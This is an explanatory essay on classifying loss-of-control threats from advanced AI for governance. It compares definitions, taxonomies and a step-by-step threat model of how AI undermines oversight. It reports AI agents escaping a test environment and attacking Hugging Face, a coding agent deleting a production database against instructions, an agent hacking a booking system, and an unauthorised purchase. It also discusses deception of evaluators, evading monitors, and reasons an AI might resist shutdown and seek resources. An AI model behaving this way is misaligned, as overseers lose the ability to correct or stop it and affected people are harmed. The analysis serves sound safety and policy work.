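# Classifying loss-of-control threats from advanced AI, and using the classes in governance

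## What loss of control means and why it is classified

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Published definitions differ on how long this must last. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the concern in the early days of computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, discusses loss of control as a risk of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

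The experimental evidence is inconclusive. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of relevant behaviours, such as deception and self-copying, and judged that together they make loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and the studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and tools. According to a 2026 article in The Indian Express, commentators dispute whether such episodes amount to a loss of control. They disagree about both the facts and the meaning of the term.

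### Agents and oversight

Most of the concern is about AI agents. An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI system combines one or more models with other software, such as a chat window. An agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and changing things in its surroundings, with little or no human involvement. It may send email, browse the web, write and run code, or hand part of the job to another agent. An agent's mistakes can take effect directly, whereas a chatbot's usually stay in the conversation until someone acts on them.

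Oversight is how people keep such a system within bounds. They direct it by setting its task and limits, monitor it by inspecting it as it runs, correct it by changing its instructions, its access or the model itself when something goes wrong, and stop it. Stopping an agent must also stop anything it has set in motion, including other agents. Some organisations also keep a "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves actions before the system carries them out.

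Uuk and colleagues use a scale of four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, the system follows orders literally, which is unsafe because a literal reading can do damage, and impossible for an order such as "Disobey me". Under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it does what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for a command. With each step, people have to specify less but find it harder to predict what the system will do next, which is a problem because they cannot reliably control what they cannot predict.

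Monitoring and correcting are limited by human attention. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort. A formal approval step may therefore provide little oversight in practice, particularly when reviewers have hundreds of approvals to handle.

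### Alignment and control

A system is aligned with its developers if it pursues the objectives they intend, and misaligned if it pursues others. It can be aligned with its developers but not with its users or with society as a whole. A system can be misaligned without malice or much sophistication. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated without trouble to the old place, because training had given it the wrong objective.

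Control is about what people can do about a system's behaviour, whatever its objectives, so they may well keep control of a misaligned system. Google DeepMind's plan for highly capable AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on this possibility. The company first tries to train an aligned model. In case that fails, it also restricts the system's access and monitors its work, as computer security specialists would with an untrusted insider. It is an open question how well such measures would hold against much more capable systems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite experts who think a sufficiently advanced system could get round human constraints.

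Researchers disagree more over whether people could lose control of an aligned system. Uuk and colleagues hold that a system perfectly aligned with its developer will remain controllable. Stix and colleagues argue that "pure malfunctions" might still occur even if researchers solved alignment. These are failures, such as software faults, that do not come from misaligned objectives, and nobody can guarantee that they will not happen.

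The two positions are closer than they look, because Uuk and colleagues study only systems that seek power, and their claim concerns a system that *robustly* pursues what its developers want. A stop command that never arrives because of a network fault has little to do with the system's objectives. Still, the position of Stix and colleagues is the safer starting point for classifying events, because it allows for failures that better training would not remove.

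### An invented case: the grid operator's agent

In an invented case, a company that operates an electricity grid uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. The agent can also issue switching orders, which are instructions to open or close circuits, for instance to take a line out of service while a crew works on it. A control-room operator suspends the agent, but a second agent, to which the first had delegated work, keeps issuing orders. Staff regain control after nine hours. The incident causes $2 billion in losses but no injuries, and at first nobody knows why it happened.

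No such event has taken place, but the setting is a reasonable one to study. Bengio and colleagues name energy grids among the critical environments where deploying an AI system affects the severity of a loss of control, and Stix and colleagues found large-scale electricity outages among the more concrete scenarios in the literature. The case also shows how oversight can partly fail, since the operator suspended an agent but the orders continued.

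Five terms help describe what such an event depends on. *Capability* is what an AI system is able to do, such as work out a valid sequence of switching orders. Stix and colleagues use the word for what the system can do under ideal conditions, which may be much more than it does in ordinary use. *Propensity* is what the system tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it checks with staff before taking an irreversible step. Neither capability nor training fully determines propensity. OpenAI's agent Operator once made a purchase without the user's consent, although the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option and OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything.

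An *affordance* is a tool, resource or connection through which the system can affect the world, such as the data link between the maintenance agent and the switching equipment. A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance, with or without human approval. A limited permission would, for example, let the agent draft a switching order but send it only after an engineer signs it. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a social media site, where a system may have the technical access to read posts but lack permission to publish any. A system may also have permission to publish but be unable to use it because it has no connection to the site.

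A system's *deployment context* is what people use it for and the environment it runs in. Stix and colleagues compare a system that transliterates archive documents for an army with one that takes part in targeting. Both run in a military environment, but a failure of the targeting system could be far more serious. Similarly, an agent that drafts staff rotas for a grid company has a different deployment context from one that sends orders to the live network, even if both use the same model.

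Capabilities and propensities are properties of the AI system, and researchers measure them imperfectly. People largely determine the system's affordances, permissions and deployment context. For example, a grid company may be unable to find out what its agent would do in every situation, but it can find out what the agent is connected to.

### Threats, threat models, incidents and near misses

A *threat* is a harm that could come about, such as a maintenance agent's work continuing after staff have suspended the agent. A *threat model* is a stated account of how a particular harm could come about, from its conditions to its outcome. For the grid, the account might begin with an agent that can delegate work to a second agent, and a suspend command that reaches only the agent it names. It would then cover the second agent's access to the switching equipment, the time staff need to find that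 agent, and the damage that builds up in the meantime. An engineer can test or break the links in this account, which isn't possible when the threat is only stated in a sentence.

An *incident* is an event that has happened, such as the nine hours in the invented case. A *near miss* is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. If the control room had found the second agent before the agent sent its first order after the suspension, the company would have had a near miss and learned much the same lesson about its suspend command without the $2 billion in losses.

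A *risk* is different from each of these. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A threat model can be detailed and coherent but describe something very improbable. Estimating the probability requires further evidence, such as records of incidents and near misses, which help less with harms that have no precedent. For loss of control, detailed threat models are often missing too, and Bengio and colleagues list this among the main gaps in the evidence.

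### What a taxonomy is for

People use "loss of control" to describe outcomes as different as human extinction and a coding agent wiping a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. Stix and colleagues discuss both. People easily regained control in the database case, but nobody would be left to regain it after extinction. Two officials who agree that loss of control should be a priority could therefore draft a law together and only later discover that they disagreed about its purpose.

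An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, described the range between those two cases as a "very wide spectrum". On a literal reading, even a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails belongs on it. Stix and colleagues warn that such vagueness may lead people to raise false alarms over small failures, miss the early signs of large ones, and come to regard the whole subject as speculation.

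A *taxonomy* is a set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. The rules matter more than the category names because they should lead two people to put the same event in the same category. In governance, the categories help people make decisions they have to make anyway.

One such decision is which threats to assess. Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice have to assess four systemic risks. Uuk and colleagues point out that loss of control is one of them, but an assessor still has to choose which forms of it to test for. Another decision is what to monitor. If the worry is that delegated work will continue after a suspension, the grid company should keep a list of every agent that can issue orders. If the worry is that staff depend on the agent, the company should check whether they can still schedule and switch without it, because a list of agents would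 not show this.

Reporting also requires classification. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI are to identify and report, so somebody has to decide whether nine hours of unwanted switching orders qualifies. The Indian Express observes that responsibility in a complex AI system can spread across the developer, the deployer, the integrator and the user until none of them appears responsible enough. One way to prevent this is to specify who must act for each category, but this works only if the parties accept the categories.

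Categories can also help in choosing a remedy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system seeks to undermine human control, from accidental ones with systemic or structural causes. It proposes circuit-breaker measures for accidental cases and escalating measures for adversarial ones. The Indian Express article on the episodes of 2026 similarly recommends stronger security where containment is weak and better alignment where objectives are badly specified. It argues that the case for slowing development becomes much stronger only if AI systems begin to defeat serious attempts to control them.

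All of this advice depends on a diagnosis, which may be late or wrong. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher cited in the article, warns that words such as "rogue" and "scheming" can carry assumptions about intention that the behaviour does not establish. The grid company's staff could not easily tell from the control room whether the second agent was pursuing an objective nobody intended or had never received the order to stop. During the nine hours, they would get little help from a scheme that sorts events only by cause. They could immediately use one that sorts events by the scale of the damage and how hard it is to interrupt, but the developer could not learn from it what to repair.

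## Choosing a definition

Before anyone can sort threats, they have to decide which events count as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues looked for a definition to borrow from other industries but found little help. In the car industry, the phrase can mean a vehicle veering off its driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. The nuclear sector uses it for both a runaway chain reaction and a missing radioactive source. AI research has no settled usage either, and most of the 130 works that Stix and colleagues reviewed do not use the term.

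### The published wordings

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, uses similar terms in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for its first thematic brief. The release treats control as lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Neither wording specifies how long the loss of control must last.

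The *International AI Safety Report* sets a stricter condition. The 2025 edition requires that AI systems no longer be under anyone's control and that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this did not make clear whether the definition covered cases in which people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. Bengio and colleagues resolve this in the 2026 edition, which requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible.

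*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors, keeps the older condition. Its definition covers "advanced AI systems" that come to operate outside human control with no clear path back. The 2025 edition had "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans). Without "such as AGI", the definition no longer points readers towards systems that do not yet exist.

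A 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness, which Stix and colleagues quote, defines loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control in more than one way. In the shortest definition, an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints". In the full definition, it diverges so far that the human operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" undesired outcomes. A third refers to reverting the system to a safe state, which may not reverse the outcomes. For example, a company can often restore an agent to yesterday's settings, but it cannot undo a power cut the agent caused.

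The broadest wording is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, joined by "or", including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope, subverting shutdown mechanisms, and behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

### Four choices behind the wordings

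These definitions differ on how capable the system must be, whether the test is control or oversight, whether people can regain control, and whether there must be harm.

| Definition | How capable is the system? | What fails? | Can people regain control? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | General-purpose model | Ability to direct, modify or shut down | Not specified | No |
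| UN panel (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | Autonomous system | Ability to direct, constrain or stop | Not specified | No |
| Safety Report, 2025 | General-purpose system | Anyone's control | No clear path | No |
| Safety Report, 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | General-purpose system | Anyone's control | Only at extreme cost, or not at all | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 (Casper and Mindermann) | "Advanced" system | Human control | No clear path | No |
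| RAND | Autonomous, general-purpose system | Human oversight | Not specified | Yes, potentially catastrophic |
| Institute for Security and Technology, full version | Not specified | Operator's ability to prevent, constrain or revert outcomes | Not specified | Yes, but it may be minor |
| US bill | Not specified | Compliance with instructions, rules, scope or oversight | Not specified | Clearly only in the last of seven cases |

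None of these wordings sets a precise level of capability, but others do. Stix and colleagues cite researchers who reserve the term for systems more intelligent than humans, or for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A definition with a high bar builds in the assumption that people lose control because the machine outwits them. This is unwise because, as the grid case shows, staff can lose control of quite an ordinary system when a suspend command reaches one agent and not another.

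*Oversight* is something people do, and *control* is what they hope to get from it. The grid operator's staff exercised oversight throughout the nine hours by watching the switching orders and trying to stop them, but they did not have control. People can also have control without oversight, since an agent that nobody is watching may stop at once when told to. A definition based on oversight would treat that agent as a problem, but one based on control would not. The terms do overlap in practice. Casper and Mindermann define control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed. RAND's test is whether oversight constrains the system, so a lapse in monitoring alone would not count as loss of control.

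Whether people can *regain control* affects which events qualify more than any other condition does. It is also the hardest to apply during an event, because it requires a forecast, and failing to find a way to regain control does not prove that none exists.

Requiring *harm* makes classification depend partly on luck. If the second agent had sent the same orders on a mild night with little demand for electricity, the losses might have been trivial, but the failure of control would have been the same. The US bill is ambiguous about whether it requires harm. Grammatically, the phrase about harm to humanity applies only to the last item, but the word "otherwise" before it could suggest that the drafters regarded the other six as harmful too. If a court read it that way, the bill would be much narrower than it looks.

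### What kind of control people have lost

These definitions all treat control as one thing. Yampolskiy's four kinds of control, introduced in the previous section, help identify what sort of failure has occurred, because each sets a different standard for what the system should have done.

Under explicit control, the standard is whether the system follows the literal order. Only disobedience counts as a failure, as when staff tell an agent to make no changes and it makes some. This standard therefore excludes any damage the system causes by carrying out an order to the letter.

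Under implicit control, an AI is expected to follow a sensible reading of the order. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* describes an Australian man who reportedly asked an AI agent to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation. It got him a place, but no sensible reading of his request included those steps.

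An intention-based definition of control reveals a subtler mistake. Suppose the grid company tells its agent to keep outages short, and the agent infers that managers would rather postpone maintenance than take lines out of service. That is a reasonable interpretation of the instruction, but it is still a failure if the managers wanted the maintenance done, and they may not notice for months.

Under delegated control, the system does what it predicts people would approve of, so there is no order to compare its behaviour with. People notice a failure only when they disapprove, or when they try to take decisions back and cannot. If they approve of everything out of habit, failures go unnoticed. Uuk and colleagues report Yampolskiy's view that delegating decisions fully is itself a loss of control, even if the results are good.

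They define loss of control as a failure of either of the two middle kinds, implicit or intention-based control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They exclude explicit control because it is unsafe from the start, and delegated control because the system would then pursue its own goals. They study only power-seeking systems because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Their verdict of "weakly plausible" therefore does not cover people gradually handing over decisions, or an agent that causes damage without tending to resist its operators.

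### Testing the definitions on a deleted database

The coding agent that wiped a production database against instructions makes a good test, because the facts are simple and people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues conclude that the EU wording can cover the deletion, since the user was evidently unable to direct the agent reliably. By the same reasoning, they argue, it could cover an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test. Even on the broadest reading, the 2025 Safety Report wording excludes the deletion because the path to regaining control was clear. The Singapore Consensus also excludes it, as does the 2026 wording, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

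The EU result is uncertain because it depends on how "or" is read. Stix and colleagues take it to mean that losing any one of the three abilities is enough. But in ordinary English, a person who has lost the ability to read, write or speak can do none of the three. On that reading, the deletion would fall outside the EU wording, because people could still shut the agent down. The UN panel's definition has the same ambiguity. The "any one" reading seems more useful for safety, because an agent that ignores instructions is a concern even if people can still shut it down. The drafters could have removed the doubt by writing "any of".

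"Reliably" is also hard to apply because neither the EU code's wording nor the UN panel's gives an acceptable rate of disobedience. One deletion shows that the agent disobeyed once, but whether people can reliably direct it depends on how often it disobeys and how often is acceptable. The acceptable rate will differ between an agent that tidies a photo collection and one that sends switching orders.

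The other definitions give different results for the deletion, which may be unintended. The US bill covers it under its first item. RAND's wording probably does not, unless the loss of one company's data counts as potentially catastrophic. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's short version, the agent plainly diverged from its authorised constraints. Under the full version, the classification depends largely on whether the company had a backup, which has little to do with the agent's behaviour.

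### Testing them on the grid case

The nine hours at the grid operator are harder to classify, because staff lost the ability to stop an agent and then regained it. The EU and UN wordings both fit while the orders continue. However, the EU code refers to a *model*, and both agents may run on a model that responds correctly to every command it receives. The UN panel's phrase "AI system" fits better, because staff could not stop one running agent or cut its connection to the switching equipment.

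Under the 2025 Safety Report wording, the answer changes over time. In the third hour, staff don't know where the orders are coming from and have no clear path to regaining control. By the tenth hour, everyone knows that such a path existed. Under the 2026 wording, the answer depends on cost. If most of the $2 billion loss came from power cuts, finding and stopping the second agent may have been quite cheap. The wording does not specify whether the cost of regaining control includes damage done in the meantime. Even if it does, $2 billion may be "extremely costly" for one company but hardly is for a country.

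RAND's definition fits well, since oversight failed to constrain the agents and a large power cut could be catastrophic. The US bill's definition fits too, but probably only under the items about breaking rules or exceeding the intended scope. The item on subverting shutdown mechanisms probably does not cover an agent that never receives a stop command.

The case also shows that the four choices leave out *whose* control matters. The Safety Report refers to anyone's control, the Institute for Security and Technology to the operator's, and Uuk and colleagues to the developer's. Suppose the company that built the agents could have remotely cut off their access to the model, but nobody in the control room knew whom to call. The agents would then have been under someone's control throughout, even though the people responsible for the grid had lost control of them for nine hours. A definition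 meant for operators of critical infrastructure should therefore specify the operator's control.

### A broad or a narrow definition

The best argument for a broad definition is that if loss of control means only irreversible loss, the first confirmed case may come too late for anyone to learn from it. Uuk and colleagues note that in the most severe scenarios, people may be unable to detect the incident, trace it to a system or recover from it. Smaller failures are therefore the only ones anyone can study.

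In its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the attack on Hugging Face as a warning about one possible route to loss of human control. The panel notes that stopping the agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

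A broad definition also gives researchers incidents to count. According to the Hindustan Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of loss-of-control incidents, recorded 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. If the definition covered only irreversible loss of control, both figures would presumably have been zero, and researchers would have seen no trend.

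But the trend is hard to interpret, because the number of reports can rise when agents behave worse, when more people use them, or when more people look for incidents. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* also quotes the UN panel's distinction between mistakes due to ignorance or chance and actions that consistently serve a goal in conflict with the user's intentions. Developers can often reduce the mistakes by making a system more competent, but greater competence can make the goal-driven actions worse, so only those actions are clearly a warning about more capable systems. A broad definition counts both together, so it includes the early warnings but does not distinguish them from the mistakes.

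Advocates of a narrow definition can point to the policies that people use the term to justify. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a five percent probability of the worst-case scenario should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a national security priority. This argument is persuasive if the worst case is a catastrophe, but it would be absurd if the worst case were a deleted database, which has already happened. When the same term covers both, evidence of the minor event can seem to support emergency measures against the major one.

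False alarms can also serve somebody's interests. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that not every surprising incident should be treated as "rogue AI". He argues that exaggerating what their systems can do helps companies such as OpenAI attract investment and influence regulation. In his view, the scenario in which AI rapidly becomes too intelligent for people to control has not happened. In the same article, the security expert Bruce Schneier takes a different view and points to the growing number of incidents.

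A narrow definition can still allow for small failures if they have another name. Casper and Mindermann use "control-undermining" for capabilities and behaviours such as evading oversight, and describe these as early warnings of loss-of-control scenarios. This lets them report growing evidence of such behaviour while holding that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. However, law and public debate would have to keep both terms. Unless its drafters also included the precursors, a rule on loss of control in the narrow sense would impose no requirements until the catastrophe had begun.

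Some of the public disagreement comes from this difference in vocabulary. Russell, who sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, told a conference that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events", the Hindustan Times reports. Timing may partly explain why his usage differs from that report's definition, since its contributors met in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. But the definition would still exclude that attack, because people stopped it within days, while Russell's usage includes it.

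The broad definition is better for reporting and investigating incidents, because a single unnecessary report does little harm. The narrow one is better for deciding whether a threat justifies extreme measures. Problems arise when an organisation uses the same definition for both purposes.

### Using grades instead of a single line

Stix and colleagues try to avoid the choice by grading events as Deviation, Bounded loss of control or Strict loss of control, according to how severe and persistent they are. They deliberately included any scenario that could reasonably fit at least one of four definitions: the EU code's, the US bill's, and those in the 2025 editions of the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios qualified. The scheme thus starts from the broadest definition available and uses the grades to separate minor events from catastrophic ones, so officials can record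 a deleted database without implying that it resembles human extinction.

These grades work well for describing events, but several decisions remain. One is whether the lowest grade, Deviation, counts as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues call it one of three degrees of loss of control, but they leave the term out of its name and warn elsewhere against raising false alarms over events that fall short of the term. This decision matters most for a company with a legal duty to report losses of control. Stix and colleagues also caution that none of the boundaries between the grades is exact, so a regulator who attached duties to a grade would have to define its boundaries more precisely.

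Timing also remains a problem, because severity and persistence are clearest once an event is over. But the grid company's staff had to choose a response in the first hour, when the event might still have turned out to be small.

The grades also don't determine which routes to a loss of control count. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scheme because its outcomes are too uncertain to grade. Casper and Mindermann include it, arguing that AI systems could gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people no longer have meaningful control over their institutions. Such a case might involve no single event to grade and no system disobeying an order.

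## Sorting threats by how control is lost

People can lose control of AI because an agent ignores a stop command or because a society slowly hands its decisions to machines. These threats have little else in common and take different measures to prevent, which is the main reason for sorting threats by cause. Published classifications variously sort them by when a system became dangerous, what its creators knew, what the system did, or whether its objectives were at fault.

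### Yampolskiy's grid

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) made what he believed was the first systematic attempt to classify the ways AI becomes dangerous. He sorts systems by when and how they acquired their dangerous property. The time is either before or after deployment. The cause is external if somebody acted on purpose, somebody made a mistake, or the system's surroundings affected it, and internal if the system changed itself. The two times and four causes give eight categories, and he provides examples of each.

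| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An insider sabotages the code | Developers build in goals that conflict with human values | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | The system improves itself and starts to pursue its own goals |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the objective of a system meant to cure cancer | A user gives an order without thinking it through | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | The system behaves well for years, then tries to take over |

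Yampolskiy considered deliberately malicious design the most important problem, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault. He also argued that sceptics could dismiss a feared side effect by saying it might never appear in a finished system, but could not dismiss a system built to do harm in the same way.

The grid's weakness is that many cases fit more than one cell. Yampolskiy admits this and says he put each problem where it was most likely to occur. An undetected bug, for example, appears among the mistakes both before and after deployment, because developers write it before deployment and it does damage afterward. He finds the line between the two stages so blurred for self-improving systems that he suggests drawing it where a system passes human intelligence. The grid is still a good checklist, but it is a poor basis for statistics because two people could count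 the same event in different cells.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, started from the grid and coded each risk by who or what causes it and whether the cause is intentional. Researchers consistently describe malicious use as caused intentionally by humans, and generally describe false information as caused unintentionally by AI systems. They agree much less about many other risks, perhaps because they dispute the causes or because the risks are more complicated.

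### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, object that Yampolskiy's grid assumes the creators of an AI system share one intention. If several systems interact and their builders had different aims, there may be no shared intention. Their own scheme borrows from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start with the outcome they want to avoid and divide its possible causes until every case is covered. It classifies society-scale harms using five questions about the creators, asked in a fixed order.

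| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | Next question |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | Next question |
| Do they intend to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference | Next question |
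| Are they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | State weaponisation |

Every case falls into exactly one of the six types if people can answer the questions. Critch and Russell point out that this alone doesn't make a scheme useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but nobody would learn anything from it. They chose accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

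Yampolskiy's grid lacks one of Critch and Russell's types, "diffusion of responsibility". Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. No single company had caused the damage, which people were able to reverse.

The tree is less helpful to engineers. One story under "worse than expected" is about an email assistant that learns to make users anxious because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. A system that hid an unintended objective from its developers would get the same label but need quite different treatment. The tree also has no obvious place for an intruder who takes over someone else's harmless agent, because its questions are about the people who created the agent.

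### Active and passive, misaligned and malfunctioning

The AI system's own behaviour does not affect the type in Critch and Russell's tree, but it is central to the distinction between active and passive loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that get round or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or that leave people with little incentive to attempt it. The class therefore depends on whether the system did something that defeated oversight or whether oversight had already stopped working.

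Active loss of control can be intentional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that someone might maliciously direct a system to undermine control, or might remove its restrictions for ethical reasons after becoming attached to it. Casper and Mindermann add that people could deliberately release highly agentic systems.

Some failures are neither active nor passive. If a network fault prevents a stop command from arriving, the agent has not opposed its operators, and the operators have not given up overseeing it. Such a fault fits the category that Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction. They argue that loss of control needs a catalyst, which is always either misalignment or a pure malfunction, and they count both as malfunctions. Their example of a pure malfunction comes from the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked about a certain string of characters, the models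 explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare that they never used it.

Stix and colleagues compare the catalyst to a spark, which causes an explosion only if there is something to explode. The explosive material in this comparison is a sufficiently capable system that has, or could obtain, enough resources and permissions to do great damage. They do not give misuse its own category, because they treat it as one way either kind of malfunction might arise.

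Their two categories cover every malfunction, because the second contains all those not in the first. But they also consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction, which would exclude most passive cases. For example, a company's AI could do exactly what its managers want while the managers lose the ability to judge or replace it.

### The active route, step by step

The best-known threat model for active loss of control starts with **an unintended objective**. Developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, AI systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade human evaluators that the answers were right, without becoming more accurate. Even when the reward is right, the system may learn the wrong lesson from it, like the agent that kept going to where the coin used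 to be. Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve this. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an AI system could combine any level of intelligence with any final goal.

Next, the objective gives the system **instrumental reasons** to gain resources and resist correction, meaning that it has reason to do these things because they help it achieve the objective. Kasirzadeh recounts a thought experiment, attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an advanced AI has the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The AI might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, even if it didn't value its own existence, because it couldn't finish the proof once it was off. According to the "instrumental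 convergence thesis", many different goals would give a system these same reasons.

Uuk and colleagues apply this argument only to agents that are sufficiently goal-directed, so it does not imply that every capable system will seek power. Design may also weaken a system's reasons to seek power. Critch and Russell discuss "assistance games", in which a system tries to serve a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, and learns about them from the person's behaviour. Deceiving that person would make the system's own information less reliable. However, they warn that such a system can still malfunction if its designers specify the game wrongly, and that a simple version does not deal with technology that changes people's preferences.

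The system then needs **an opportunity**, which Stix and colleagues say it might get in two ways. People may grant it wide access because they misjudge the risk or feel pressure from competitors, or the system may get around its limits and gain access nobody meant it to have.

Finally, **correction fails**. People may not notice the problem in time, or the system may prevent them from changing or stopping it. Yampolskiy treats the failure to build a system that cooperates with its maintainers as a design mistake in its own right. This mistake is particularly bad because developers need that cooperation to fix all their other mistakes.

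The grid operator's second agent would be an example of this route only if training had given it an objective such as completing every job on the schedule. It would also have to treat the suspension as an obstacle to that objective, have the access to carry on, and defeat or avoid the staff's attempts to stop it. If it had the same objective but stopped when told, it would be misaligned, but the staff would still have control.

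### The assigned task by a forbidden route

Some episodes of 2026 do not fit this account very well. The agent that hacked a gym's booking system was trying to get its user a place in a Pilates class, as he had asked, but it used the wrong method. This also differs from "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well without achieving what people wanted, because the agent did get him the place.

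Whether this case is misalignment depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, which clearly includes hacking a gym. Stix and colleagues define it by the system's goals, so the case counts only if "without breaking the rules" was part of the goal.

One practical way to tell the two apart is to consider what the agent would do if the user withdrew the task. An agent that breaks into a booking system only to get its user a place has no reason to continue once the user no longer wants one, whereas an agent with an unintended objective might. The two also need different fixes. The booking agent's developer needs to make it respect limits, and giving it different goals would not help.

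The boundary between the forbidden-route category and active loss of control is not sharp. Minsky's imaginary machine, for example, is also carrying out an assigned task by a forbidden route, though on an extreme scale. If a task gives an agent a reason to prevent its own cancellation, the case becomes active loss of control, even though a person chose the goal. Resistance to correction is therefore a better dividing line than the origin of the goal. An agent that breaks a rule but stops when told belongs in the forbidden-route category, while breaking a rule to avoid being stopped counts as active loss of control.

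### Motive or behaviour

Several of these rules depend on motive. When the motive is a person's, investigators can use ordinary evidence, such as a vendor's emails or its engineers' accounts of what they expected. It is much harder to establish why an AI system did something. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence of any behaviour that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, with seven assessments of individual studies. They still report doubts about whether the systems were deceiving people in pursuit of a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts. A model's written reasoning may not settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that penalising models for evading oversight can lead them to produce outputs that evade the monitoring instead.

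One answer is to leave motive out. The same report defines capabilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects. It defines deception, for example, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the system is conscious. A grid operator could similarly have a category for "an agent that kept acting after a suspension", and two investigators could agree on the first day that the case belonged there.

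This category contains both agents that never received the command and agents that received it and carried on. Repairing the link should solve the problem if the command got lost, but an agent that had a reason to continue may find another way to do so after the repair. Investigators cannot predict whether a repair will work without some account of the cause, so Casper and Mindermann want assessments to cover why systems use control-undermining capabilities as well as how often.

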